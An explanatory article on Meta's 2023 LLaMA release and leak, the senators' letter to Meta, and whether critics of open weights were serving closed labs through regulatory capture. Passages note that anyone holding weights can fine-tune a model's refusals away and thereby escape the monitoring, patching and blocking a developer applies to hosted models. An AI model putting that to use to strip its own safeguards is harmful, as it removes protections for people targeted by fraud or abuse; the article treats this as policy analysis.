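# Pressure on Meta over its open-weight AI releases in 2023, and what it shows about the charge of regulatory capture

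## What are open-weight models, and what is the charge of regulatory capture?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers that a model's training produces, and whoever has them can run the model on their own machines and change how it behaves. In 2023 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, shared the weights of its LLaMA language models, first with selected researchers and later with almost anyone. Two US senators, several nonprofit groups and a group of street protesters objected. They worried that nobody can recall a model once strangers have copies of it, a problem the protesters called "irreversible proliferation".

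OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, kept the weights of their best models private in 2023 and offered access to the models as a service. A limit on publishing weights would restrain Meta but not these "closed labs". Some critics concluded that warnings about open weights served the closed labs, and called this regulatory capture.

### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

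A language model consists of a short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The program turns a piece of text into numbers, combines them with the weights, and calculates a probability for every word that might come next. It then picks a word, adds it to the text and starts again. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described four sizes of Meta's model, with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, the smallest model's weights take up about 14 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.

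A model's weights are numbers set by training, which starts from random values, runs the model on an enormous body of text, and adjusts each value slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Meta's researchers used between 1 and 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each model, and the largest needed about 21 days on 2,048 specialised chips. This stage produces a base model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

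A base model is trained only to continue text. Given a request for a recipe, it may write a recipe or more requests for recipes. Given the opening of a threatening letter, it will most likely write the rest of the letter.

Developers then turn the model into a helpful assistant by fine-tuning it, which is further, much cheaper training that changes how it behaves. They may train it on examples of questions with good answers, or have people rate its answers and adjust the weights to favour the ones people prefer. Models learn to refuse harmful requests largely at this stage, so someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model again on different examples and train the refusals out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

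### Using a company's servers and holding a copy

Most people who use a language model never have access to its weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an API (an interface that lets one program call on another), and the company's computers send back text. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and APIs, to the unrestricted release of weights, training data and code. The important difference in the dispute over Meta is whether the user has a copy of the weights.

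Writing for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley compared how two models responded to a request for a note used in a common fraud, in which the writer pretends to be the recipient's son and asks for money to get out of trouble. OpenAI's ChatGPT refused, while LLaMA wrote the note, as one would expect of a base model that nobody had tuned to refuse.

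Suppose a fraudster finds a prompt that still gets a hosted model to write scam notes, and he sends them to several hundred pensioners. His requests pass through the company's servers, so the company can spot hundreds of near-identical notes coming from one account and block it. It can also patch the model so that his prompt stops working, and the patch reaches every user at once because the company runs the only copies. If the trouble is bad enough, it can withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds other controls, such as limiting how fast each customer can send requests and investigating abuse afterwards.

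If the same fraudster downloads a copy of the model, the developer loses all of those controls. He runs the model on his own computer, where the developer cannot see what he does, and he has no account to block. The developer can publish a better-behaved version, but he can ignore it. It can also ask the websites that host the file to remove it, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a serious obstacle for casual misusers, but his copy will still work and he can pass it to his friends. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can close an open one.

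The difference in control between hosted and open-weight models is not absolute. A company's control over a hosted model helps only to the extent that the company uses it, and the senators' own letter listed malware, phishing and fraud that people had carried out with ChatGPT. Many users of open models rent computers from a firm that runs the models for them, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer could arrange some monitoring with such firms. The largest open-weight models of 2026 need so much computing power that Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced actors to misuse them, whereas the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA ran on a single graphics chip.

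Honest users benefit from the developer's loss of control. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can examine the model's internals and repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer has retired the model. Kapoor and colleagues count these among the main benefits of open release, along with letting people outside the developer decide what counts as acceptable behaviour for a model. Any limit on open weights gives up some of these benefits in exchange for more control.

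A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, even if the developer withholds everything else. Open source typically also requires the training code and data, and a licence that does not restrict who may use the model or for what. For this reason, the head of the Open Source Initiative, quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source*, said the second version of Meta's model was not open source. Its licence requires services with more than 700 million monthly users to get special permission.

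### Where the companies stood in early 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, which was not yet an open-weight model by the definition above. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered the weights under a noncommercial licence to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories, and Meta decided on each application. Meta said it was releasing the model because few researchers could afford to train large models, which held back work on bias, toxic output and misinformation. Fortune (2023) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company was "committed to this open model of research". Access remained restricted for about a week, until somebody leaked the files.

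OpenAI and Google had chosen the closed approach. OpenAI offered ChatGPT through a website and its models through an API, and the senators named its GPT-4 and Google's Bard as the standard examples of closed systems. Google had also published papers about powerful models, such as PaLM and Chinchilla, without releasing the models to the public. Anthropic, a younger company founded by former OpenAI staff, began offering its model Claude as a service in March 2023. The label "closed" describes these companies at the time, but OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and Bengio and colleagues record that it released open-weight models again in August 2025.

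Open-weight models existed before LLaMA, including Meta's OPT and a model from an international research project called BLOOM. Touvron and colleagues judged that none of them could compete with Chinchilla or even a mid-sized PaLM, but claimed that LLaMA could. In their tests, the 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size, and the 65-billion-weight version was competitive with the best models Google had described. Until Meta shared LLaMA, the strongest models had been held by companies that could monitor how people used them.

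Each side had business reasons for its policy. A company that sells access to a model loses customers if they can download an equally good one for free. Meta was not selling access, and openness set it apart from rivals that were. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said within days of the leak that he thought Meta was exploiting an "open access" niche to distinguish itself.

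### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends the public rules that govern it towards its own interest. In the classic account, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that capture is the predictable result of unequal stakes. As *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarises his reasoning, a rule that costs each citizen a few cents may be worth millions to one firm, so the firm hires lobbyists and the citizens do nothing. Over time the rules come to protect the firm's place in the market while still looking like oversight.

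Capture can happen without bribery. Regulators often rely on the industry for technical knowledge, officials move between public office and company jobs, and companies help decide which problems reach the agenda. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that politicians in a hurry to protect the public from AI may unwittingly hand influence to the largest firms. It cites the scholar Thomas Metcalf, who argues that the AI industry is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

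Scholars disagree about how much the term covers. Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which the same paper quotes, includes any process by which special interests affect what the state does, even when the effects are good. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's definition, which appears in *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), requires a regulator to advance the interests of an industry or special interest group in place of the public's. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, likewise write of industry putting private welfare before public welfare. The difference matters for open weights because, if a closed lab lobbied for a rule that really did protect the public, only Dal Bó's definition would count that as capture.

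Capture can also make rules either too weak or too strict. In the 17 interviews behind *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, experts on AI policy feared mostly that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and the industry's power to set the agenda came up in 15 of the interviews. The complaint about open weights is instead that influence would produce rules that are too strict on the wrong companies. The definition covers both cases, so a company that lobbies against limits on weights may be seeking capture just as much as one that lobbies for them.

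### Four versions of the charge

People who accuse critics of open weights of regulatory capture often make several accusations without separating them. The division of the charge into four claims is this reference's own.

The origin claim is that the closed labs invented the danger, or knowingly inflated it, to hold back open rivals. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, came close to this in an interview with The Australian Financial Review at the end of October 2023. Business Insider (2023) reported him as saying that large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He feared that compulsory licensing for AI would "crush innovation" (SiliconANGLE, 2023), but added that he supported thoughtful regulation. The claim is about what the labs believe, so it does not apply to a company that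 sincerely overestimates the danger.

The agency claim is that people outside the companies, such as the nonprofits and the protesters, act for the closed labs, which fund them or coordinate with them. For example, the claim would be true of a small charity that published a call to ban downloadable weights if a closed lab had paid for the work and seen the draft, and the charity had disclosed neither.

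The alliance claim is that sincere critics can be useful to closed labs that want the same rules, even though the critics don't work for them. Economists explain this pattern with a story Bruce Yandle told in the 1980s. Baptists wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the same law because it removed their competition for a day. The two groups did not need to speak to each other. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the story to AI and casts the advocates of AI safety as the Baptists. A closed lab would be the bootlegger if, for instance, it used a protester's warning about open weights to get legislators to agree to a licensing scheme that suited its own business.

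The effect claim is that the rules the critics sought would favour the closed labs, whatever anyone intended. Suppose a law required every developer to be able to withdraw a model on a regulator's order. A company that hosts its model could comply by switching off a server, but a company that had published its weights could not comply, so the law would amount to a ban on open release even if its drafters never mentioned one. *The Open-Weight Paradox (2026)* raises a broader form of this worry, that routing advanced AI through a handful of cloud providers deepens everyone's dependence on them without by itself making anyone safer. Some of Meta's critics saw the problem too. In their letter criticising the company over LLaMA, Blumenthal and Hawley also warned that centralised AI could "further entrench incumbent tech firms".

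Some of these claims can be true while others are false. The alliance claim requires a critic to be sincere and the agency claim requires a critic to be hired, in senses that exclude each other, so at most one of the two can be true of any single critic. The effect claim can be true whether or not any of the others are. On its own, it is not strictly an accusation of capture, because a rule can help an industry that did nothing to get it.

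### The events of 2023

Nonprofit groups made their requests for limits on open weights in the course of the same year. The other main events, in order, were these:

- 24 February: Meta announces LLaMA and invites researchers to apply for the weights.
- 3 March: a link to the leaked weights appears on the message board 4chan.
- 6 June: Senators Blumenthal and Hawley write to Zuckerberg and ask for answers by 15 June.
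- 18 July: Meta releases Llama 2 with Microsoft as its partner, and this time permits most commercial use.
- 29 September: protesters gather outside Meta's office in San Francisco.

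## How did the LLaMA weights get out, and how did people react?

### What Meta released in February 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 with a research paper, in which Touvron and colleagues set out to show that a developer could match the leading models using public data alone. They trained the four LLaMA models on web pages, Wikipedia, books, computer code and scientific papers, and tested them on 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). On school mathematics problems, the largest LLaMA got 50.9 per cent right, close to the 52.4 per cent of a similar-sized Google model with extra training in mathematics. On a broad exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 63.4 per cent, far ahead of GPT-3's 43.9 but behind the 69.3 of Google's much larger PaLM. The researchers suspected that it trailed PaLM because their data contained too few books and academic papers.

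They also ran one small fine-tuning experiment, in which brief extra training on examples of instructions raised the largest model's score on the 57-subject exam from 63.4 to 68.9 per cent.

The paper's tests for harm covered toxic language, stereotypes and truthfulness. The largest model produced more toxic text than the smaller ones, and slightly more still when the prompt asked for a polite and respectful answer. Only 57 per cent of its answers to a set of trick questions were truthful. Touvron and colleagues warned that such tests were not enough to understand the risks. None of the tests measured how much the model would help someone send spam, commit fraud or write malware, which became the main worries after the leak.

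Meta also gave the models' small size as a reason for sharing them, since small models are easier to retrain and adapt to particular uses. It relied on the application form and the licence to prevent misuse. The *LLaMA License Agreement* limited the models to noncommercial research, barred people in sanctioned countries from using them, and prohibited work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The licence gave Meta grounds to sue anyone who broke it, but it did not stop them from copying the files.

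Some people expected the arrangement to fail. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought Meta was sending the weights to "seemingly anyone with a .edu address", the kind American universities use. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 319*, recalled that at the end of February he had offered his readers a $100 bet that the weights would be on a file-sharing network within six months. They appeared on one about a week later.

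### The leak

Someone using the name "llamanon" posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, in a discussion where users tried out chatbots for role-play. The post shared them as a torrent, which lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so nobody can remove it by shutting down a central server. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023), which draws on a report in The Register, dates it to the evening of Thursday 2 March, Indian time.

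Somebody then submitted a request to add the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can propose changes to a public project. They wrote that the torrent would "save bandwidth" and put the link beside the address of Meta's application form, apparently as a joke about the form. A second request linked to a different set of weights. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer with access to both the official and the leaked files, told The Verge that they matched.

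Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, made the files much easier to get. He had earlier put together Books3, a collection of books that Meta used to train LLaMA. Presser told The Verge on 6 March how he did it, and published the transcript online as shawwn. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours to download, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link that Meta had sent to the person who leaked the model. The link fetched the weights straight from Meta, about 20 times as fast as the torrent.

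Presser publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within about two hours. He spent 90 minutes copying the files to a commercial storage service that charges nothing for downloads, then changed his download script to use the copy. His project page, under the username shawwn, listed the full set at 219 gigabytes. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and he assumed thousands of people had downloaded the model.

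None of these accounts identifies llamanon. Presser doubted that llamanon was a Meta employee. Meta approved applicants one by one, and he reasoned that it must have generated a separate link for each, so the link inside the torrent would lead back to one approved applicant. He expected Meta to find the match by checking its list. His inference is plausible, but he had no inside knowledge of Meta's system, and the link would identify only the person whose access the leaker used. The leaker could have borrowed that access from a colleague or stolen it. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the origin of the leak.

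### How Meta responded

Meta did not deny the leak, and it defended how it had released the model. It told several news organisations that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but added, "we believe the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". A longer version of the statement, in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, said that Meta had shared earlier language models in the same way. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reports that Meta also said it would keep sharing its research openly.

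At the same time, the company tried to get the copies taken down. Within days, Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, circulated a notice of one of Meta's takedown requests and cautioned users against uploading the weights. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice. Meta alleged that most or all copies of one project infringed its rights as much as the original did, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects. At the end of the month, Presser disputed Meta's copyright claim, arguing that nobody could own copyright in a model trained on publicly available data.

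These requests did not affect the torrent, and Presser had pointed out in early March that determined hackers could get the model without his help.

### How quickly people built on the weights

In its first week the leaked model was of little use to most people. The Verge compared it to an apartment block with plumbing but no doors or furniture. Stella Biderman, who directed the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, expected computing power to be the main obstacle, since most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version. Many who did get a version running were disappointed with it. Presser blamed much of this on the default settings in Meta's code, which let the model repeat itself endlessly, and by 7 March he had published better settings.

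Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, reduced the hardware problem on 10 March with a program called llama.cpp. It used quantization, which means storing each weight less precisely, to round 16-bit weights to 4-bit values. This shrank the smallest model from about 14 gigabytes to 4, and the 13-billion-weight model to just under 8, small enough for a good laptop's memory. The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, though nobody had yet measured how much.

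The software developer Simon Willison ran the smallest model on his laptop that night and the 13-billion-weight model the next morning, as he describes in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023). He had expected to wait several more years to run a GPT-3-class model on his own machine. On 12 March another programmer got the smallest model working on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap, tiny computer, at about ten seconds per token, or over three minutes for a 20-token sentence. By 13 March somebody had it running on a phone, even more slowly.

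That day a group at Stanford University also showed how cheaply the model could learn to follow instructions. For *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), they used 175 instructions and answers written by people to prompt an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to produce 52,000 more, for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on this data took three hours on eight specialised chips and cost less than $100.

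The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. This was a small test of single requests, and the students acknowledged its limits. Alpaca also made plain mistakes, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Willison (2023) noted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that the students had probably tested the full-size model, so their result did not show how well the compressed version on phones would do.

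The price of about $600 covered only the last step, since Meta had paid for the base model and OpenAI had paid for the model that wrote the examples. For someone who already had the weights, however, that step was the only one left to pay for. OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its service to develop competing models, which was one reason the Stanford group prohibited commercial use of Alpaca.

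Alpaca may not have come from the leak, since a university laboratory was the kind of applicant Meta had invited, and Taori and colleagues thanked Meta for releasing LLaMA. They asked the company for guidance before publishing their fine-tuned weights, and in the meantime published only the training method, data and code. They acknowledged that this would help bad actors as well as researchers, but judged the benefits to research to be greater. Anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could now repeat the procedure. The group put a content filter on its public demonstration and a hidden statistical mark in its output so that others could detect it, but recognised that people who trained their own version could avoid both. They later shut the demonstration down, partly because the filter did not work well enough.

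### The first reactions

The Verge described a dispute between people who wanted wide access to AI models and people who wanted developers to release them more cautiously. Both sides could cite the leak as an example. Jeffrey Ladish, whom The Verge identified as a cybersecurity researcher, told people to "get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Phishing uses fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Ladish blamed Meta's decision to share the models, which he called a terrible idea.

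Chris Meserole, who ran an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, was more sympathetic to Meta. He told CyberScoop that the company had tried to strike a balance by giving access to researchers but not the public. He thought the leak had left the model "in the worst place of all", because it was still fairly closed to the general public but open to anyone malicious who looked for it.

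*Runaway LLaMA*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, starts from much the same observation and uses it to argue for openness. According to the article, criminals would use the leaked files regardless, while conscientious researchers, such as the Stanford group still withholding Alpaca's weights, would respect Meta's copyright. On this view, restricting a model after a leak mostly hinders people who would have done good with it.

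The argument is strong once the files are out, since criminals have them either way. It is much less relevant to whether a company should release the next model, which criminals do not yet have. Meserole, too, was criticizing where Meta's compromise had ended up, and he did not say whether he would have preferred full release or none.

Clark was the only one of these speakers whom the press identified as working for a closed lab, a job that gave him a commercial interest in the subject. He wrote in his newsletter on 6 March that Meta was shortening the time between the development of powerful capabilities and their spread across an "ungovernable" internet. He called this a kind of "race to the bottom", in which developers moved from the greatest control over their models to the widest distribution.

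The newsletter was milder than the press coverage suggested. Clark added that he was not claiming the release was "necessarily bad", and that he expected people to do a lot of great science with LLaMA. CyberScoop quoted the line about a race to the bottom but not this qualification. It also quoted a warning that somebody was more likely to discover a dangerous feature in a model if more models were in circulation. Clark had introduced that warning as "some thinking" among people who work on AI policy, but CyberScoop left out those words, so the view appeared to be simply his own.

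This bears on the origin claim, the accusation that closed labs invented or knowingly exaggerated the danger. Someone trying to frighten officials about a rival's model would have little reason to predict that it would lead to great science. But Clark was not neutral. He put the item under a heading that predicted models would keep spreading "until AI policy goes through vast changes". One newsletter is also weak evidence of what Anthropic or the other closed labs told officials in private.

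Several people defended the spread of the weights. Di Ferrante thought that open systems would prevent a monopoly in which only OpenAI and a few other companies could offer complex models. Willison also thought the technology was too important for a small group of companies to control, but he expected people to use models like LLaMA for spam, automated romance scams, hate speech, disinformation and radicalisation, and he accepted that the companies' limited controls would no longer apply. Since nobody could un-invent the technology, he thought people should focus on finding good uses for it.

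Presser gave two reasons to expect little harm. He told The Verge that using a language model for evil takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend not to have. He also recalled that people had called GPT-2 dangerous in 2019, when OpenAI was deciding whether to publish it, and that it had caused no widespread harm in the four years since. Presser's own view that LLaMA was close to GPT-3, a far more capable model than GPT-2, weakens that comparison. His point about effort also became somewhat weaker as people, with his help, made LLaMA easier to use. On his project page he accepted that open access to AI might become dangerous within the next ten years, but wrote that "we're not there yet".

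Biderman criticised the leak, although her laboratory published its own models for anyone to use. She told The Verge that if people did not respect a company's good-faith attempt to share its work, companies would trust researchers less and find it harder to release anything. Meta nonetheless published Llama 2 for almost anyone to use in July.

### What misuse people documented

The reports of March 2023 describe many possible harms but only one specific case of abuse. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, built a chatbot on the 13-billion-weight model and connected it to Discord, an online chat service. Users nicknamed the bot BasedGPT and prompted it to write hate speech. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, which reported the case, Ortega said he had obtained the model legitimately. If that is true, he could have built the bot without the leak, and the case counts against Meta's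 release of the model to approved applicants.

There was also little evidence of malicious use of language models in general, including hosted ones. Sayash Kapoor, who later co-wrote *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed at the time that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use "for a while now", but that there did not seem to be any documented cases. They counted only uses that people intended to be harmful, which excluded many other cases of misuse, such as students cheating with ChatGPT, websites full of AI-written spam and news articles full of AI-written errors.

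The Verge quoted their observation just five days after the leak, so it could cover only those few days. Fraudsters would hardly have had time to set up an operation with the weights by then, let alone to be caught. The letter that Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) sent to Meta three months later did not settle the matter either, since it opened with a complaint about the model's "potential" for misuse in spam, fraud, malware and harassment.

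Misuse of downloaded weights is also unusually hard to document, because the developer has no record of it and a fraudulent email rarely shows which model wrote it. An investigator would usually need the culprit's computer, a confession, or a public boast to prove a case. The BasedGPT case became known because Ortega ran his bot in public and talked about it. A fraudster would do neither, so the documented cases are probably the ones people made public, and there is no good way to estimate how many others there are.

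This difficulty weakens confident claims on both sides. A lack of proven cases does not show that the leak was harmless, because nobody was in a position to see most of any harm it caused, but critics cannot assume that the harm was large either. Even a proven case would leave open how much the leak contributed, since the same person might have used another open model, received LLaMA from Meta through the application form, or used a hosted chatbot.

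## What did Senators Blumenthal and Hawley ask of Meta?

On 6 June 2023, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about Meta's LLaMA model, copies of whose weights had been circulating for three months. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. They asked Meta to explain within nine days how it had weighed the risks of releasing the model. They did not ask Meta to withdraw LLaMA, which it could no longer do, or to promise never to release another model. The letter came without a subpoena, so Meta had no legal duty to reply.

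### The case against the release

In their letter for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, the senators' main argument was that "centralized AI models can be more effectively updated and controlled" when people abuse them, whereas a model like LLaMA would always be available to criminals once it was public. They limited the claim to "this stage of technology's development", which left them room to change their minds later.

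The senators also accused Meta of carelessness, and put the word "leak" in quotation marks. They said Meta had shared the weights so freely that it "should have known" they would spread. They had some grounds for this, since Jack Clark of Anthropic had bet on a leak before it happened. But they did not know how many researchers Meta had approved or how it had checked them, and they asked the company about both in the same letter. They added, without giving a source, that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. They thereby implied that Meta might not have minded losing control of the files. Meta's takedown requests in March are some evidence against that, although they came after the files had spread and could have served mainly to protect its copyright.

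The senators then complained that Meta appeared to have made no "meaningful risk assessment" before the release. They relied on the LLaMA research paper and on the model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses and known limits. They found measurements of bias in these documents but few details of any steps to prevent abuse. This fairly described the tests that Touvron and colleagues had reported.

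The senators went further when they wrote that Meta seemed not to have considered the ethics of "its public release". Meta had announced a release to approved researchers, so its documents would not have discussed a public one. Meta could also have assessed the risk without publishing its assessment. The evidence supported a narrower complaint, that Meta had published nothing about what would happen if the weights leaked, although a leak was easy to foresee.

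The senators argued that LLaMA lacked safeguards because it wrote the scam note that ChatGPT refused to write, and said that it also gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to refuse and Meta had not tuned its base model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of publishing the weights. Meta could have fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse before sharing it, and OpenAI could have offered an untuned model through its website. Open weights matter because someone who holds them can train the refusals out. The senators did not make that point, which would have been a stronger argument than the note, since almost anyone can write such a note without help.

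Lastly, the senators contrasted Meta's "dearth of information" with the fuller documentation that OpenAI had released for ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 that described the dangers its testers had looked for and what the company had done about them. Meta had published nothing comparable for LLaMA. The senators compared only what the companies had disclosed about safety, and Meta had been more open about training data. Touvron and colleagues had listed LLaMA's data sources, whereas Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a critic of current AI systems, had told the same subcommittee in May that one of his greatest concerns about GPT-4 was that outsiders did not know what data had gone into it.

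### Were the examples specific to open weights?

The letter contains several examples of abuse, and only some of them depend on anyone being able to download a model.

The best example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had released openly. People used it to make violent and sexual images, including fake pornography of real people. Blumenthal was more precise at a hearing in July, when he described a group that had built a version of Stable Diffusion expressly to make sexual material without the subjects' consent. Building such a version is much easier with access to the model's weights.

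The senators cited a poor statistic for this example. They wrote that such fakes "disproportionately feature women 96% of the time", citing a Fast Company article. Its headline gives 96 per cent as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic, not the share that feature women. The figure also covered only videos, whereas Stable Diffusion produced still images, so it could not measure how people had used that program.

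The senators next cited the abuse of ChatGPT, a closed model, using a report by the European police agency Europol and a Vice article about obscene content involving children. By introducing this example with the word "even", they implied that if people could abuse a model its owner supervised, they could abuse an unsupervised one more easily. That reasoning is sound but incomplete. The example also shows that a company's control over its model had not prevented the abuse. The senators offered no evidence of how often OpenAI's supervision had stopped someone, so the example could not show how much worse open weights would be.

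Two examples involved LLaMA itself. In the first, people had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, a dating service. This could deceive the people they were messaging, and the leak made it possible for users whom Meta had not approved, but a hosted chatbot can also write dating messages. The second was Alpaca, the Stanford model built on LLaMA, which the university took offline after it gave false and troubling answers. The article that the senators cited also gave rising costs as a reason for the shutdown, but they left this out.

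Alpaca is a weak example for the senators' case. The university ran the chatbot itself and could switch it off, which by their own argument is the advantage of a centralized model. Closed chatbots were also known to give false answers, and Blumenthal had complained about this at length in May, naming ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

The senators cited no case of LLaMA being used for the crimes that worried them most. They wrote that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting the model, and acknowledged that the full scope of abuse "remains to be seen". The letter gives good reasons to think that publishing weights removes a form of protection, but very little evidence of how much harm had followed in LLaMA's case.

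### The senators' case for open models

The senators wrote a long paragraph on the benefits of openness before they set out the risks. They called open-source software and open data "an extraordinary resource" for science, technical standards and transparency. They also wrote that many experts "compellingly argue" that open access makes AI safer, because a larger community can look for a model's weaknesses and ways to fix them.

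The senators also accepted Meta's stated reason for sharing LLaMA, which was that researchers needed to do more work on bias, toxic comments and false answers. They agreed that having the full model allows kinds of research, testing and collaboration that are harder with closed systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

Their other argument for openness was economic. As AI becomes more important to competition between companies, they wrote, concentrating expertise in a few of them could stifle innovation and strengthen the firms that already dominate the market. They concluded that open-source AI could help make AI systems "robust and safe" and keep "a few select corporations" from dominating the field.

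These are substantial concessions, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the senators were repeating a closed lab's talking points. A lobbyist for OpenAI would have had no reason to name his client's best model as an obstacle to safety research. But politicians risk little by making such concessions, and in the rest of the letter the senators put the burden of justification entirely on Meta. They also did not say how they would keep the benefits of openness if developers stopped publishing weights. They asked Meta whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API or a sandbox, a restricted environment on Meta's own computers. Either would have made a leak less likely but, by the senators' own account, would have supported less research than access to the full model.

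### The nine questions

The senators' first question, in five parts, was about what Meta had done before the release. They asked whether the company had assessed the chance of LLaMA reaching people it had not approved, whom it had consulted, how it had chosen the researchers, what safeguards it had used, and what others it had considered.

They then asked whether Meta had tracked where the model went after the leak and what people did with it, including fraud and spam aimed at users of Meta's own platforms. They requested copies of any takedown notices and legal threats. They also asked what Meta had done during and after training to stop LLaMA from assisting with fraud, self-harm and cybercrime, and whether the leak had changed its plans for sharing models.

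The questions about future releases were the most consequential. Besides asking about APIs and sandboxes, the senators asked under what conditions Meta thought it necessary to provide full access to a model. They asked whether it had a policy for keeping some models from the public, for example once a model became very good at particular tasks or passed a certain number of weights. They also asked whether it would publish its risk evaluations in a form similar to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. A company could answer all of these questions and still publish weights. But the senators treated restricted access as the norm, so that a developer needed a reason to depart from it, and they used a closed lab's document as the standard for disclosure.

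In their last two questions, which did not concern open weights, the senators asked whether Meta had trained LLaMA on posts or other data from users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, and when it used personal data for AI research. Earlier in the letter, they had noted that Meta was already under a consent decree, a binding settlement, with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law. Part of the letter continued an older dispute about how Meta treats its users' privacy.

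Meta does not appear to have answered these questions publicly, though it may have replied privately. Zuckerberg declined to comment when VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked him about the letter, but he told Meta's staff at a company meeting that he remained committed to an "open science-based approach to AI research". Blumenthal described the letter at the July hearing without mentioning an answer. The week after the company meeting, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans to let businesses use the next version of LLaMA.

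### The first accusations of capture

VentureBeat gathered reactions within days, under a headline that called the letter a threat to open-source AI. Nobody it quoted defended the letter, and several suspected that the closed labs were involved.

William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI and creator of a popular open-source tool for training models, found the letter "super surprising". He said he did not want to feed conspiracy theories, but that it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". This is close to the agency claim, which accuses outside critics of acting for the closed labs, though here the critics are senators. Falcon described only a feeling and offered no evidence of coordination.

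At the hearing in May, Blumenthal thanked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a witness from IBM for meeting senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do". *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), the press release from Senator Hawley's office that accompanied the letter, notes that the letter followed a hearing with Altman. However, companies brief legislators about many things, and these statements do not show that Altman discussed LLaMA with the senators or saw their letter.

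Steven Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, named Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. He thought that Microsoft, working through OpenAI, was "running scared", as it had been of the free operating system Linux in the late 1990s. Weber recalled that Steve Ballmer, then a leading executive at Microsoft, had tried to convince people that open source was evil, when it was really a competitive threat to Windows. This history shows that a large software company can present a commercial threat as a public danger, but not that Microsoft did so in 2023, and Weber did not explain how its fears had reached the senators. Six weeks after the letter, Microsoft became Meta's partner for the release of Llama 2. This counts against his theory, although a company that sells computing power can profit from an open model while backing a closed one.

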